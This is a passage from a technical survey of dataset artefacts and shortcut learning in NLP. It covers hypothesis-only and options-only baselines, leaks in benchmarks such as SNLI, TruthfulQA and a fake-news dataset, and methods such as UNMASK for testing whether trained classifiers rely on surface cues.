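Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Trained on hypotheses alone, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, whereas always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test data from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on data from different genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. Its accuracy barely fell on the unfamiliar genres, so most of the clues it used probably came from the writing task rather than the topics. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

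Later models have not improved much on fastText's SNLI accuracy. A hypothesis-only BERT reached 70.1% in Feng and colleagues' experiments, only three points higher. This suggests that single words and adjacent word pairs contain most of the information about the label in SNLI's hypotheses.

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten NLI datasets. They modified InferSent, a neural network that normally encodes both sentences, to encode only the hypothesis. The figures are percentages of labels predicted correctly on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they come from the development set whose genres also appear in the training data.

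| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote hypotheses to fit a label | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | people wrote hypotheses to fit a label | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| SPR | a program converted another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
| SciTail | people labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| JOCI | people labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
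| FN+ | a program converted another dataset | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| ADD-1 | people labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SICK | people labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | people labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| DPR | a program converted another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

Poliak and colleagues saw no consistent trend across the three methods, so they are cautious about attributing the problem to asking people to write hypotheses. The datasets with smaller gains also tend to have a more common majority label, which leaves less room for improvement. SPR has a large gain even though no crowd worker wrote its hypotheses.

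On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat 80.6%, the best published result for a system that also used the premises. But general knowledge is often enough to judge SPR's hypotheses, such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", as with the hypotheses about sentient experts. The score doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from such knowledge and how much from writers' habits, so the auditor still has to read examples that the classifier got right.

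### Six surface features of an answer

The classifiers above could use any word, which makes them sensitive but hard to interpret. In 2026, Namjoo and colleagues instead gave a logistic regression only six numbers for each answer: the count of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and the proportion of distinct words. The classifier never received the question, and none of the six numbers describes the answer's topic.

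On the 790 answer pairs in the revised TruthfulQA, a classifier given incomplete input distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUC of 0.715. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 and varied by only about 0.017, so chance can't explain the result.

Most of the leak comes from negation. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 0.625, while dropping any other single feature lowered it by less than one point. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and 0. Namjoo and colleagues caution that denials often suit questions about misconceptions, so the accuracy of 0.689 is due partly to a quirk of the benchmark and partly to its subject. Either would help a model that had learned to prefer denials.

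They also note that 68.9% is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, 66.9%. As they partly concede, this comparison is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems. The leaderboard measures how models respond to the questions, while the logistic regression had trained on most of the benchmark's answers and their labels.

The same six features gave very different results on other datasets. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the AUC was 0.973, but it fell to 0.544 without the features for length and regularity. With all six, the AUC was 0.641 on MultiNLI, 0.591 on SNLI and 0.509 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The PIQA result is statistically distinguishable from chance, but the difference is too small to matter much.

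The order of the two NLI datasets is the reverse of their order with fastText. This makes sense because the six features include negation and length but can't represent words such as "sleeping" or "outdoors", which reveal many of SNLI's labels. A surface audit measures only the leaks its features can represent, so its scores are a poor guide to which dataset leaks more overall.

### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

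In another version of the baseline, for multiple-choice tests, the classifier sees all the options but not the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training data, they trained on half its test set and evaluated on the other half.

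| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

TruthfulQA's makers had already revised it to remove a shortcut. The original version offered several options, and other researchers found that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The revision kept one true and one false answer per question, but Chandak and colleagues' model still reached 83% accuracy.

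Qwen3-4B's 83% is well above the 69% from six surface features, but the extra points need not come from artefacts. The model saw both answers side by side and could also draw on its knowledge of many facts. An answer such as "The seeds pass through your digestive system" is recognisably true even without the question. Namjoo and colleagues similarly attribute much of language models' success at judging truthfulness from the options alone to world knowledge. A high score on TruthfulQA is therefore not proof that a model used the question, but the 83% overstates how much of the benchmark depends on writing style.

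The results for MMLU-Pro are harder to explain by the model's knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for this benchmark, bringing the total from four to ten. The options-only model was 14 points above guessing on MMLU and 31 points above on MMLU-Pro, although MMLU-Pro's questions are supposed to be harder. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse in general, which fits the patterns in the hypotheses GPT-4 wrote. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new options.

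### A fake-news dataset that one field can solve

Metadata can leak the label too. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* examines a popular dataset of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles, on which published classifiers often exceed 99% accuracy. All the real articles came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets fact-checkers had flagged.

A classifier that received only each article's subject field reached a perfect F1 of 1.000. The real articles have two subjects, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others, so a simple lookup can separate them without machine learning. A script that feeds every column to a classifier will exploit this difference without anyone noticing.

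The text also gives away the label, since the tag "(Reuters)" occurs in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Yet removing the agency's name and the duplicates only lowered the F1 of a classifier trained on headlines and articles from 0.9935 to 0.9814. After the same removals, headlines alone still gave an F1 of 0.9265.

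The remaining clues come from many differences between the publishers' house styles. Reuters articles often contain "said" and the names of weekdays, while the fake articles mention videos, featured images and Getty, a photo agency. F1 was still 0.926 after the 1,000 words with the largest weights were deleted. A word cloud would have shown some of these words, but removing them one by one would not have produced a clean dataset.

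Even the complete article is arguably incomplete input, because checking whether a story is true usually requires outside evidence. The dataset also contains no false story from Reuters and no true story from the flagged outlets, so a classifier cannot learn from it to distinguish truth from the Reuters style. The classifiers trained on it ranked political claims from an independent dataset only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. However, those claims average only 18 words, so the change from long articles to short statements may explain some of the failure.

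### Why a low score proves little

A baseline may fail because it is too weak. DPR's hypotheses repeat the whole premise with its pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The false version would be "People raise dogs because people are obedient". Most readers could choose between these without the premise, and Poliak and colleagues expected the format to suit a hypothesis-only model. Their model, which had only a few thousand examples to learn from, did no better than always predicting the most common label. A modern language model would probably do much better, and it would do so by using the common sense that DPR is meant to test.

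The result also depends on whether the auditor prompts a model or fine-tunes it. Given only MMLU-Pro's options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training, and 41% after fine-tuning. A more serious example is GoldenSwag, which other researchers made by selecting questions from HellaSwag, an older benchmark, after finding that prompted models could answer up to 70% of HellaSwag without seeing the question. Prompted models do worse on the selected questions. But the fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag, so the selection had removed one kind of leak and apparently made another more common.

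A small test set can also hide a leak. The six surface features scored an AUC of 0.500 on RTE, an NLI dataset, but Namjoo and colleagues had only 277 examples, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.435 to 0.571. It includes 0.559, the AUC for ANLI, where they found a clearly significant leak.

Some artefacts are invisible in either part of the input alone, however strong the classifier and however large the dataset. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing six code words. Each premise contains A, C or E, each hypothesis contains B, D or F, and the combination determines the label:

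| | Hypothesis with B | Hypothesis with D | Hypothesis with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise with A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise with C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise with E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label. In a dataset containing only these nine combinations, neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only classifier can beat chance, but a model that receives both parts can memorise the table and get everything right without learning anything about inference. Schwartz and Stanovsky's example shows the same effect within a single sentence, where "not" and "good" reveal the label only as a pair.

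To see whether real data contain such patterns, Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier each SNLI hypothesis along with the last noun of its premise. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers commonly class as "hard".

One of these examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The classifier predicted entailment from this sentence alone. When it also received the noun "camera", it correctly predicted contradiction. Its training data contained several captions about children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child cries.

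Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artefact because they consider the extra noun useless to a person. That may be too strong, since people tend to smile for cameras, and someone who had to guess might reason the same way. But the classifier was certainly not given the information that the boy was smiling, and a hypothesis-only test could not have detected the pattern. Auditors can extend the baseline by adding back one premise word at a time, although they can't try every combination.

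### Why a high score does not show what other models do

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that NLI models rely heavily on artefacts, partly because three leading models did much worse on the examples that fastText had misclassified. But those examples may also be harder for other reasons. A hypothesis-only classifier can use only the clues in the hypothesis, whereas a model given both sentences can compare them. Elazar and colleagues stress that these are two different models, so the success of the first shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but doesn't show that the second uses those clues.

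In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one copy of RoBERTa on only the hypotheses in SNLI and another on both sentences. The first reached 70% accuracy and the second 91%. The 21-point gap means the second model must have used the premise for at least some examples, but it could still have ignored the premise whenever the hypothesis contained a strong clue.

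They tested this by taking 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, and rewriting each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. In one hypothesis, a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the correct label was contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would tend to keep giving the old label.

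The model that saw both sentences predicted the new label 73% of the time on average. Its accuracy was highest, at 90%, when a contradiction became an entailment, and lowest, at 42%, when a neutral pair became an entailment. For the other four kinds of change, it was 76% to 78%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, which overlooks the 42% result, but the results support their main claim that the model could often override the clues in the hypothesis.

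The clues may still have had an effect, since the model scored 73%, well below its 91% on ordinary test examples. The extra details that workers put into neutral hypotheses may still have biased the model towards that label. The rewritten examples may also have been harder to judge, and the figures are imprecise because there were only 50 examples for each kind of change.

Elazar and colleagues studied ten datasets, covering NLI, paraphrases, reading comprehension and questions about images, and replaced one part of each input with the corresponding part of another example. Some models kept their original answers much more often than others, depending mainly on the dataset. How well incomplete input predicted a dataset's labels did not reliably indicate whether a model trained on complete examples would ignore the changed part.

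## Checking whether a trained model relies on the artefact

To find out whether a model that receives both sentences uses the clues in the hypotheses, an auditor has to test that model. It helps to know first why training would teach a model a shortcut.

### Why training rewards a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels. The usual loss for one example, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With three labels, a classifier that has learned nothing gives each a probability of one third, so its loss is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

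In the invented dataset from the earlier sections, "sleeping" occurs in 10 entailed, 8 neutral and 60 contradictory hypotheses. Suppose a classifier sees only this word and predicts the three labels with matching probabilities of 13%, 10% and 77%. Its loss is then 2.05 nats on each entailed example, 2.28 on each neutral one and 0.26 on each contradiction. The average over all 78 examples is 0.70 nats, more than a third below the 1.10 nats it would get by giving each label equal probability, even though it never reads a premise.

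A simple classifier also learns this early. Suppose it has one weight for each combination of word and label, and all the weights start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the number of examples with that word and label, minus the number expected from the classifier's initial predictions. For "sleeping" and contradiction, this difference is 60 − 26 = 34. For "man" it is 310 − 300 = 10, although "man" is more than ten times as common, and for "trombone" it is 0.7. These differences are the excess counts suggested as a measure of size in the section on word clouds. A word therefore has to be fairly common and unevenly distributed across the labels to have much influence at first.

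The 18 examples in which "sleeping" is not a contradiction now account for 71% of the remaining loss, so the classifier can still reduce its loss a lot by learning to compare the two sentences. The possible reduction is much smaller when exceptions are rare. For "nobody", which has only 13 exceptions in SNLI's training data, predicting the label from the word alone already gives an average loss of less than 0.04 nats.

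### Which features a model learns

Most examples contain several features that predict the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They used artificial data to test how the two interact. Each input was a list of 100 numbers that encoded two features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was never more reliable than that, but the researchers could make it more available by amplifying its signal.

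Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut's signal was strong enough, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. Networks with more layers were more biased towards the shortcut, while linear models were relatively unbiased.

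A theoretical analysis of a very wide network with one hidden layer gives a rule for which of two features the network is more sensitive to. Under simplifying assumptions, it is the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the strength of the feature's signal and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between each class's average and the boundary between the classes. A more predictive feature has a higher μ, such as 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this rule, the network would be more sensitive to the less reliable of these two features once its signal was more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The rule doesn't predict how large the difference in sensitivity would be.

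Hermann and colleagues found the same tendency in a classifier of bird photographs, which relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. The classifier became better at recognising birds in unusual settings when the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour. They did not test text. The word "nobody" is probably more available than the relation between two sentences, because a model has to detect only one token, but this is an extrapolation from results on numbers and images.

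Language models show similar preferences. Suppose every passage of code in a training set is in Spanish and every passage of prose is in English. A language model fine-tuned to separate the two could learn either difference. When given Spanish prose or English code, it tends to classify by language. Both features predicted the training labels perfectly, so a difference in how predictive they were can't explain the preference.

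Comparing many pairs of features like this gives each one a feature strength, a number that works much like a chess rating. The larger the gap between two features' strengths, the more heavily the model relies on the stronger one. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, tend to be strong, while features that require judgement, such as whether the passage contains falsehoods, tend to be weak. But the ranking depends on the training method, and fine-tuning a whole model gives a noticeably different order from fitting a linear classifier to its internal activations.

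Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the correct label rose. The measure also missed shortcuts that a model learned after another shortcut. Pretraining probably changes availability too, which could explain why pretrained models relied less on the top words in QNLI than a network trained on the same data without pretraining.

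### Salience scores

Salience is the quickest check because it needs only the trained model and some examples. If "sleeping" is the most salient token whenever a model predicts contradiction, the model may be using it as a shortcut. But the word would probably also have a high salience score if the model were comparing it with a premise about running. Salience alone is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but it can help in choosing what to test next.

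The scores also depend on how the auditor computes them. For example, salience clouds made with one method showed the film ratings, while those made with another mostly did not. Some auditors instead use attention weights, which determine how a model like BERT combines information from different tokens. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) use attention in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* because it is simple and fast to compute, but they warn that other researchers have manipulated attention scores to deceive the people who read them.

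Token scores are least useful when the shortcut is a relation between sentences. For example, models trained on MultiNLI often predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. If a test hypothesis repeats every word, an auditor can't tell from highlighting all of them whether the repetition affected the prediction.

The training data can also help explain a model's mistakes. An influence function estimates how much a prediction would change if a particular training example were given more weight. The auditor finds the training examples that most influenced a mistake, then computes which tokens made them influential. These examples usually contain some words that their two sentences share and some that they don't, so if the influential tokens are mostly shared words, the model probably used repetition as a clue.

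This method assumes that the influence estimates are accurate and that the auditor already has examples on which the shortcut causes mistakes. Someone must also notice what the highlighted words have in common. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, criticise reliance on human assessment as slow and open to misjudgement.

### Comparing datasets to separate shortcuts from legitimate clues

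Wang and colleagues tried to automate that judgement for tasks such as classifying reviews. They scored every word's importance using BERT's attention and predicted probabilities, with a penalty for rare words. They then applied the same model to two collections, such as film reviews and restaurant reviews, and looked for words that ranked high in only one, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews. A word like "good" should rank high in both.

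"Delicious" also matters in only one of them, although it is a good sign of a positive restaurant review. To separate such words from shortcuts, the researchers replaced each suspicious word with synonyms. A model that had learned what "delicious" means should give the same answer for a synonym, so they kept a word on the list only if the replacements lowered accuracy. Human annotators confirmed shortcuts including "burgers" and "patio" in restaurant reviews, and brand names such as "Pyrex" in reviews of kitchen products.

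The comparison assumes that at least one dataset lacks the shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that this is rarely true when the datasets share an annotation procedure. Negation words are correlated with the contradiction label in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so comparing these two datasets would make "nobody" look like a legitimate cue for contradiction.

It also assumes that legitimate words can't be shortcuts. Haraguchi and colleagues object that a model that labels "This movie is not good" positive because of "good" is using a shortcut, even though that word helps it classify reviews in every collection.

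The third assumption, that synonyms preserve the meaning, fails in some of the published examples. In one complaint about a container for keeping bread fresh, the researchers changed "bread" to "loaf", and the prediction changed from negative to positive. The new sentence is about keeping "loaf I made fresh", which is ungrammatical. In another review, they replaced "iPhone" with "ipod", which is a different device. The model may have reacted to the odd wording or the changed meaning rather than to the missing word.

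### Errors on examples where the cue points to the wrong label

A model can correctly label a contradiction containing "sleeping" by relying on either the word or the meaning of the two sentences. The 18 entailed and neutral examples with "sleeping" distinguish these possibilities better, because a model that relies on the word will get them wrong. The auditor compares how often the model predicts contradiction for these examples and for entailed and neutral examples without the word. If the rate is 33% with "sleeping" and 10% without it, the model probably relies on the word.

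Haraguchi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. In each of 1,000 examples, they hid tokens one at a time, starting with the least salient, until the model's prediction changed. They recorded the last set of visible tokens that still gave the original prediction, then looked for the same tokens in ANLI. The table shows four of the triggers they found in hypotheses.

| Trigger in the hypothesis | Predicted label | Correct on MultiNLI when the model predicts it | Share of ANLI examples with the trigger that get this label | Change in F1 from the ANLI average, in points |
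|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | contradiction | 99.3% | 80.3% | −9.0 |
| not | contradiction | 94.5% | 55.0% | −55.6 |
| soon | neutral | 100% | 64.1% | −6.5 |
| is, always | neutral | 96.6% | 60.8% | −5.2 |

The result for "not" is the most striking. On MultiNLI, predicting contradiction when the hypothesis contained "not" was nearly always right, but on ANLI the model's F1 for such examples was only about 22, against 77.8 overall. The researchers had not seen the trigger "soon" in earlier work, and a reader of a word cloud might easily have missed it.

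The shares in the fourth column are harder to interpret because they include examples where the predicted label was correct. The high F1 on ANLI is surprising, since the dataset was designed to be difficult. The researchers downloaded a model that was already fine-tuned, so it may have seen similar data.

The model may also make the mistakes this kind of check counts because negation makes a hypothesis with "not" more complicated and so harder to judge. Looking at which wrong label the model gives helps distinguish this cause from reliance on the artefact, but can't fully separate the two.

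### Editing the cue out of an example

An auditor can edit an example and compare the model's predictions before and after. Suppose the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". The auditor could change the hypothesis to "The man is having a bath", which still contradicts the premise. A model that uses the meaning of both sentences should still give contradiction a high probability. If that probability falls from 95% to 60%, the original prediction relied partly on something in the original wording.

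Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises to test whether a model can override a clue. This edit tests whether the model needs the clue, and a model could pass either test and fail the other.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the second kind of test in UNMASK, a program that looks for surface patterns and then checks whether a classifier uses them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI:

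1. GPT-4o, a large language model, read 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposed up to five patterns, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. This gave 625 candidates.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o repaired faulty code. After removing duplicates and patterns that matched much the same examples, the program had 172 left.
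3. The program then used the labels. It tested which patterns went with which label on 70% of the pairs, limiting the expected share of false alarms, and repeated the test on the other 30%. It ranked the patterns that passed both tests and kept the top ten.
4. For each of the ten, the program checked whether the classifier predicted the associated label too often on examples where it was wrong.
5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The Python code confirmed that the pattern had gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again, within a fixed limit.
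6. The program compared the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. It counted a pattern as verified if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave p < 0.01.

The third step measures the link with an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the invented dataset, the odds of contradiction are 60 to 18 with "sleeping" and 940 to 1,982 without it, so the odds ratio is about 7. The ten patterns from MultiNLI were:

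| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop in points | Edited pairs | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | both models |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | 188 | both models |
| More than 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | 141 | both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | both models |
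| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | 152 | both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | both models |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
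| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | neither |

The drops are evidently BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the patterns verified only for BERT. All ten patterns had passed the weaker check for errors in step 4 with both models, but one failed the edit test for BERT and four failed it for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava trained three copies of each model with different random seeds, and the same patterns failed each time.

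The odds ratio predicted the size of the effect poorly. The three patterns of shared words have some of the lowest odds ratios but the largest drops, perhaps partly because they are common. More than two shared words occur in 88.5% of entailed pairs, whereas the pattern with the highest odds ratio occurs in only 1% of contradictions.

Ravuru and Srivastava cite that last pattern as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not always lead to a shortcut. The result is better described as inconclusive. The pattern's average drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drop for two patterns that passed the significance test. It failed the test because the program had only 27 pairs for it, and the researchers estimate that a test that small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

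Models trained on the same dataset can rely on different shortcuts. For the pattern with "there", "was", "is" or "are", a typical run on 78 edited pairs gave p = 0.0025 for BERT but 0.91 for RoBERTa, although the correlation in their training data was identical. An auditor who had tested only BERT would have been wrong to assume that RoBERTa used the same shortcut.

### What an edit can change besides the cue

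If an edit changes the correct label, even a perfect model should change its answer. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had one graduate-level reviewer check 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The reviewer found that 98 edits removed the pattern and 94 left the correct label unchanged. Of the 50 MultiNLI edits, 45 left the label unchanged. The other five were borderline, as when an edit weakened "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reading would accept them all.

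If a tenth of the edits really changed the correct label, a perfect model's probability for the old label would fall by up to 10 points on average, about as much as the drops in the table. An error rate that high is unlikely for the three patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa's probabilities barely changed on the same edits. RoBERTa's results can't rule it out for the patterns of shared words, where both models' probabilities changed, and the reviewer read only five edits for each pattern.

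An edit can also change a sentence's length, vocabulary or fluency. Removing "never" may take one small change, but reducing the number of shared words can mean rewriting most of a sentence, which may explain some of the large drops in probability for shared words. A useful control would be to rewrite a similar number of words while keeping the pattern. If the probability falls as far, the rewriting itself probably caused the drop.

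UNMASK also removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same example, so Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each drop is an upper bound on one pattern's contribution. In CivilComments, removing interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 24 points. Removing only the interjections did not have a significant effect (p = 0.068).

Other edits remove too little. In one MultiNLI hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples could take the form of a pagoda, because no one knew the style. In GPT-4o's version, they "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is unknown. The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to the listed words, the measured drop understates how much it relies on negation.

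UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two sentiment datasets, IMDB film reviews and SST-2. Most were lists of words such as "terrible" or "excellent". Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred in enough examples for the edit test, and the program verified none of them. The average drops were 0.67 points for IMDB and 0.26 for SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the task is supposed to measure. They used only one BERT model for each dataset.

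They also suggest that the models had learned to ignore these correlations, which doesn't follow. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in other words, and the rest of the review is usually critical too. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on the listed words when other evidence was available. The word "terrible" could still cause it to misclassify a review that was positive overall.

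Haraguchi and colleagues did find such failures with a different sentiment model. It labelled 97.5% of Amazon reviews containing "worst" as negative, and its F1 on them was 25.4 points below its average. Many neutral reviews combined praise with complaints, and the model seems to have based its label on one and ignored the other. The two findings are compatible, because UNMASK tested whether a model needed certain words, whereas Haraguchi and colleagues looked at whether those words misled it.

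UNMASK's distinction between sentiment words and shortcuts also doesn't hold up well on CivilComments. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect there, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. Six of the other patterns contained terms for religion, race or sexual orientation, and a model that treats those as signs of toxicity is more clearly at fault. Someone still has to judge whether a model should rely on a pattern, because the edit test measures only how much it does.

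### Retraining without the verified patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the verified rules to retrain the models. For each pattern, they sampled equal numbers of examples with and without it under every label, so it no longer predicted the label in that sample. They then compared several ways of using these groups, including Deep Feature Reweighting, which *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* describes as retraining only a model's last layer on data where the spurious correlation no longer holds.

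On MultiNLI, the most effective method for BERT combined the main model with a simple one that used only the patterns, and weighted the groups differently. Accuracy on HANS, a test set where shared words don't reliably indicate entailment, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started higher on HANS and improved less, from 74.5% to 78.6%.

A much simpler search, which picks the ten words with the highest PMI, achieved a large part of this gain. In a version of the method without group weights, those words raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK's patterns. The researchers ran the PMI version with only one random seed, so the difference of about three points is uncertain.

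For CivilComments, the researchers measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and demographic group. Retraining BERT's last layer raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used the same approach with hand-labelled groups had reported 70.1%. Retraining with PMI words reached only 64.8%. However, PMI words did better than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% against 66.0%) when the researchers used the method with a second model. The best way to find shortcuts therefore depended partly on how the researchers removed them.

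They also repeated the edit test on some of the retrained BERT models from MultiNLI. Retraining the last layer reduced the average drop by 62%, but the same models were 3.4 points less accurate on MultiNLI and no better than before on HANS. On the hardest combination of label and negation in MultiNLI, accuracy fell from 62% to 38%. Edits also have less effect on a model that has become less confident overall, so a smaller drop is good evidence of a repair only if accuracy holds up on examples where the shortcut fails.

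## Measuring the effect on generalisation

If a test set contains an artefact, a model's score can overstate how well the model does the task. The model can then make more mistakes than its score suggests when someone uses it on text where the artefact is absent or reversed.

In the invented dataset from the earlier sections, a program that guesses contradiction whenever it finds "sleeping" is right 77% of the time. In sentences about a hospital ward at night, the word might be equally common under all three labels, and the same program would be right 33% of the time. If only 10 of 78 ward sentences containing "sleeping" were contradictions, it would be right 13% of the time. Removing the artefact from the test set would make the score a better measure of the program's ability, but the program would still mislabel most of the ward sentences that contain the word.

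### Why an ordinary test misses both harms

An ordinary test set is a random part of the same dataset, so the examples containing "sleeping" have about the same mix of labels there, and the program again scores about 77%. A program that reads the premises could get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show whether a program uses them.

The test set contains some exceptions that could expose a shortcut, but there may be very few. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched MultiNLI's training data for pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261. The training set has 392,702 pairs, so a test set of 10,000 drawn in the same way would contain about seven of the exceptions. A model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

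Even those exceptions may be a weak test of whether a model uses the shortcut. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could label these correctly with a second shortcut about negation and still use the first one everywhere else.

### Easy and hard examples

To see more than the overall score, Gururangan and colleagues split the existing test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it labelled incorrectly. They then tested three neural networks trained on both the premise and the hypothesis. The figures are percentages of correct labels, and the MultiNLI test data come from the same genres as the training data.

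| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

These results date from 2018, and none of the three networks is close to current standards. DIIN, the best of them, was 20.7 points less accurate on hard SNLI examples than on easy ones.

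Gururangan and colleagues correctly write that the easy examples account for the bulk of the models' success, but this would be true of almost any model because 67% of SNLI's test examples are easy. They supply 72% of DIIN's correct answers, only slightly more than their share of the test. The gap between DIIN's accuracy on easy and hard examples is better evidence of the artefacts' effect. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would have scored zero on the hard examples, and DIIN did far better than that.

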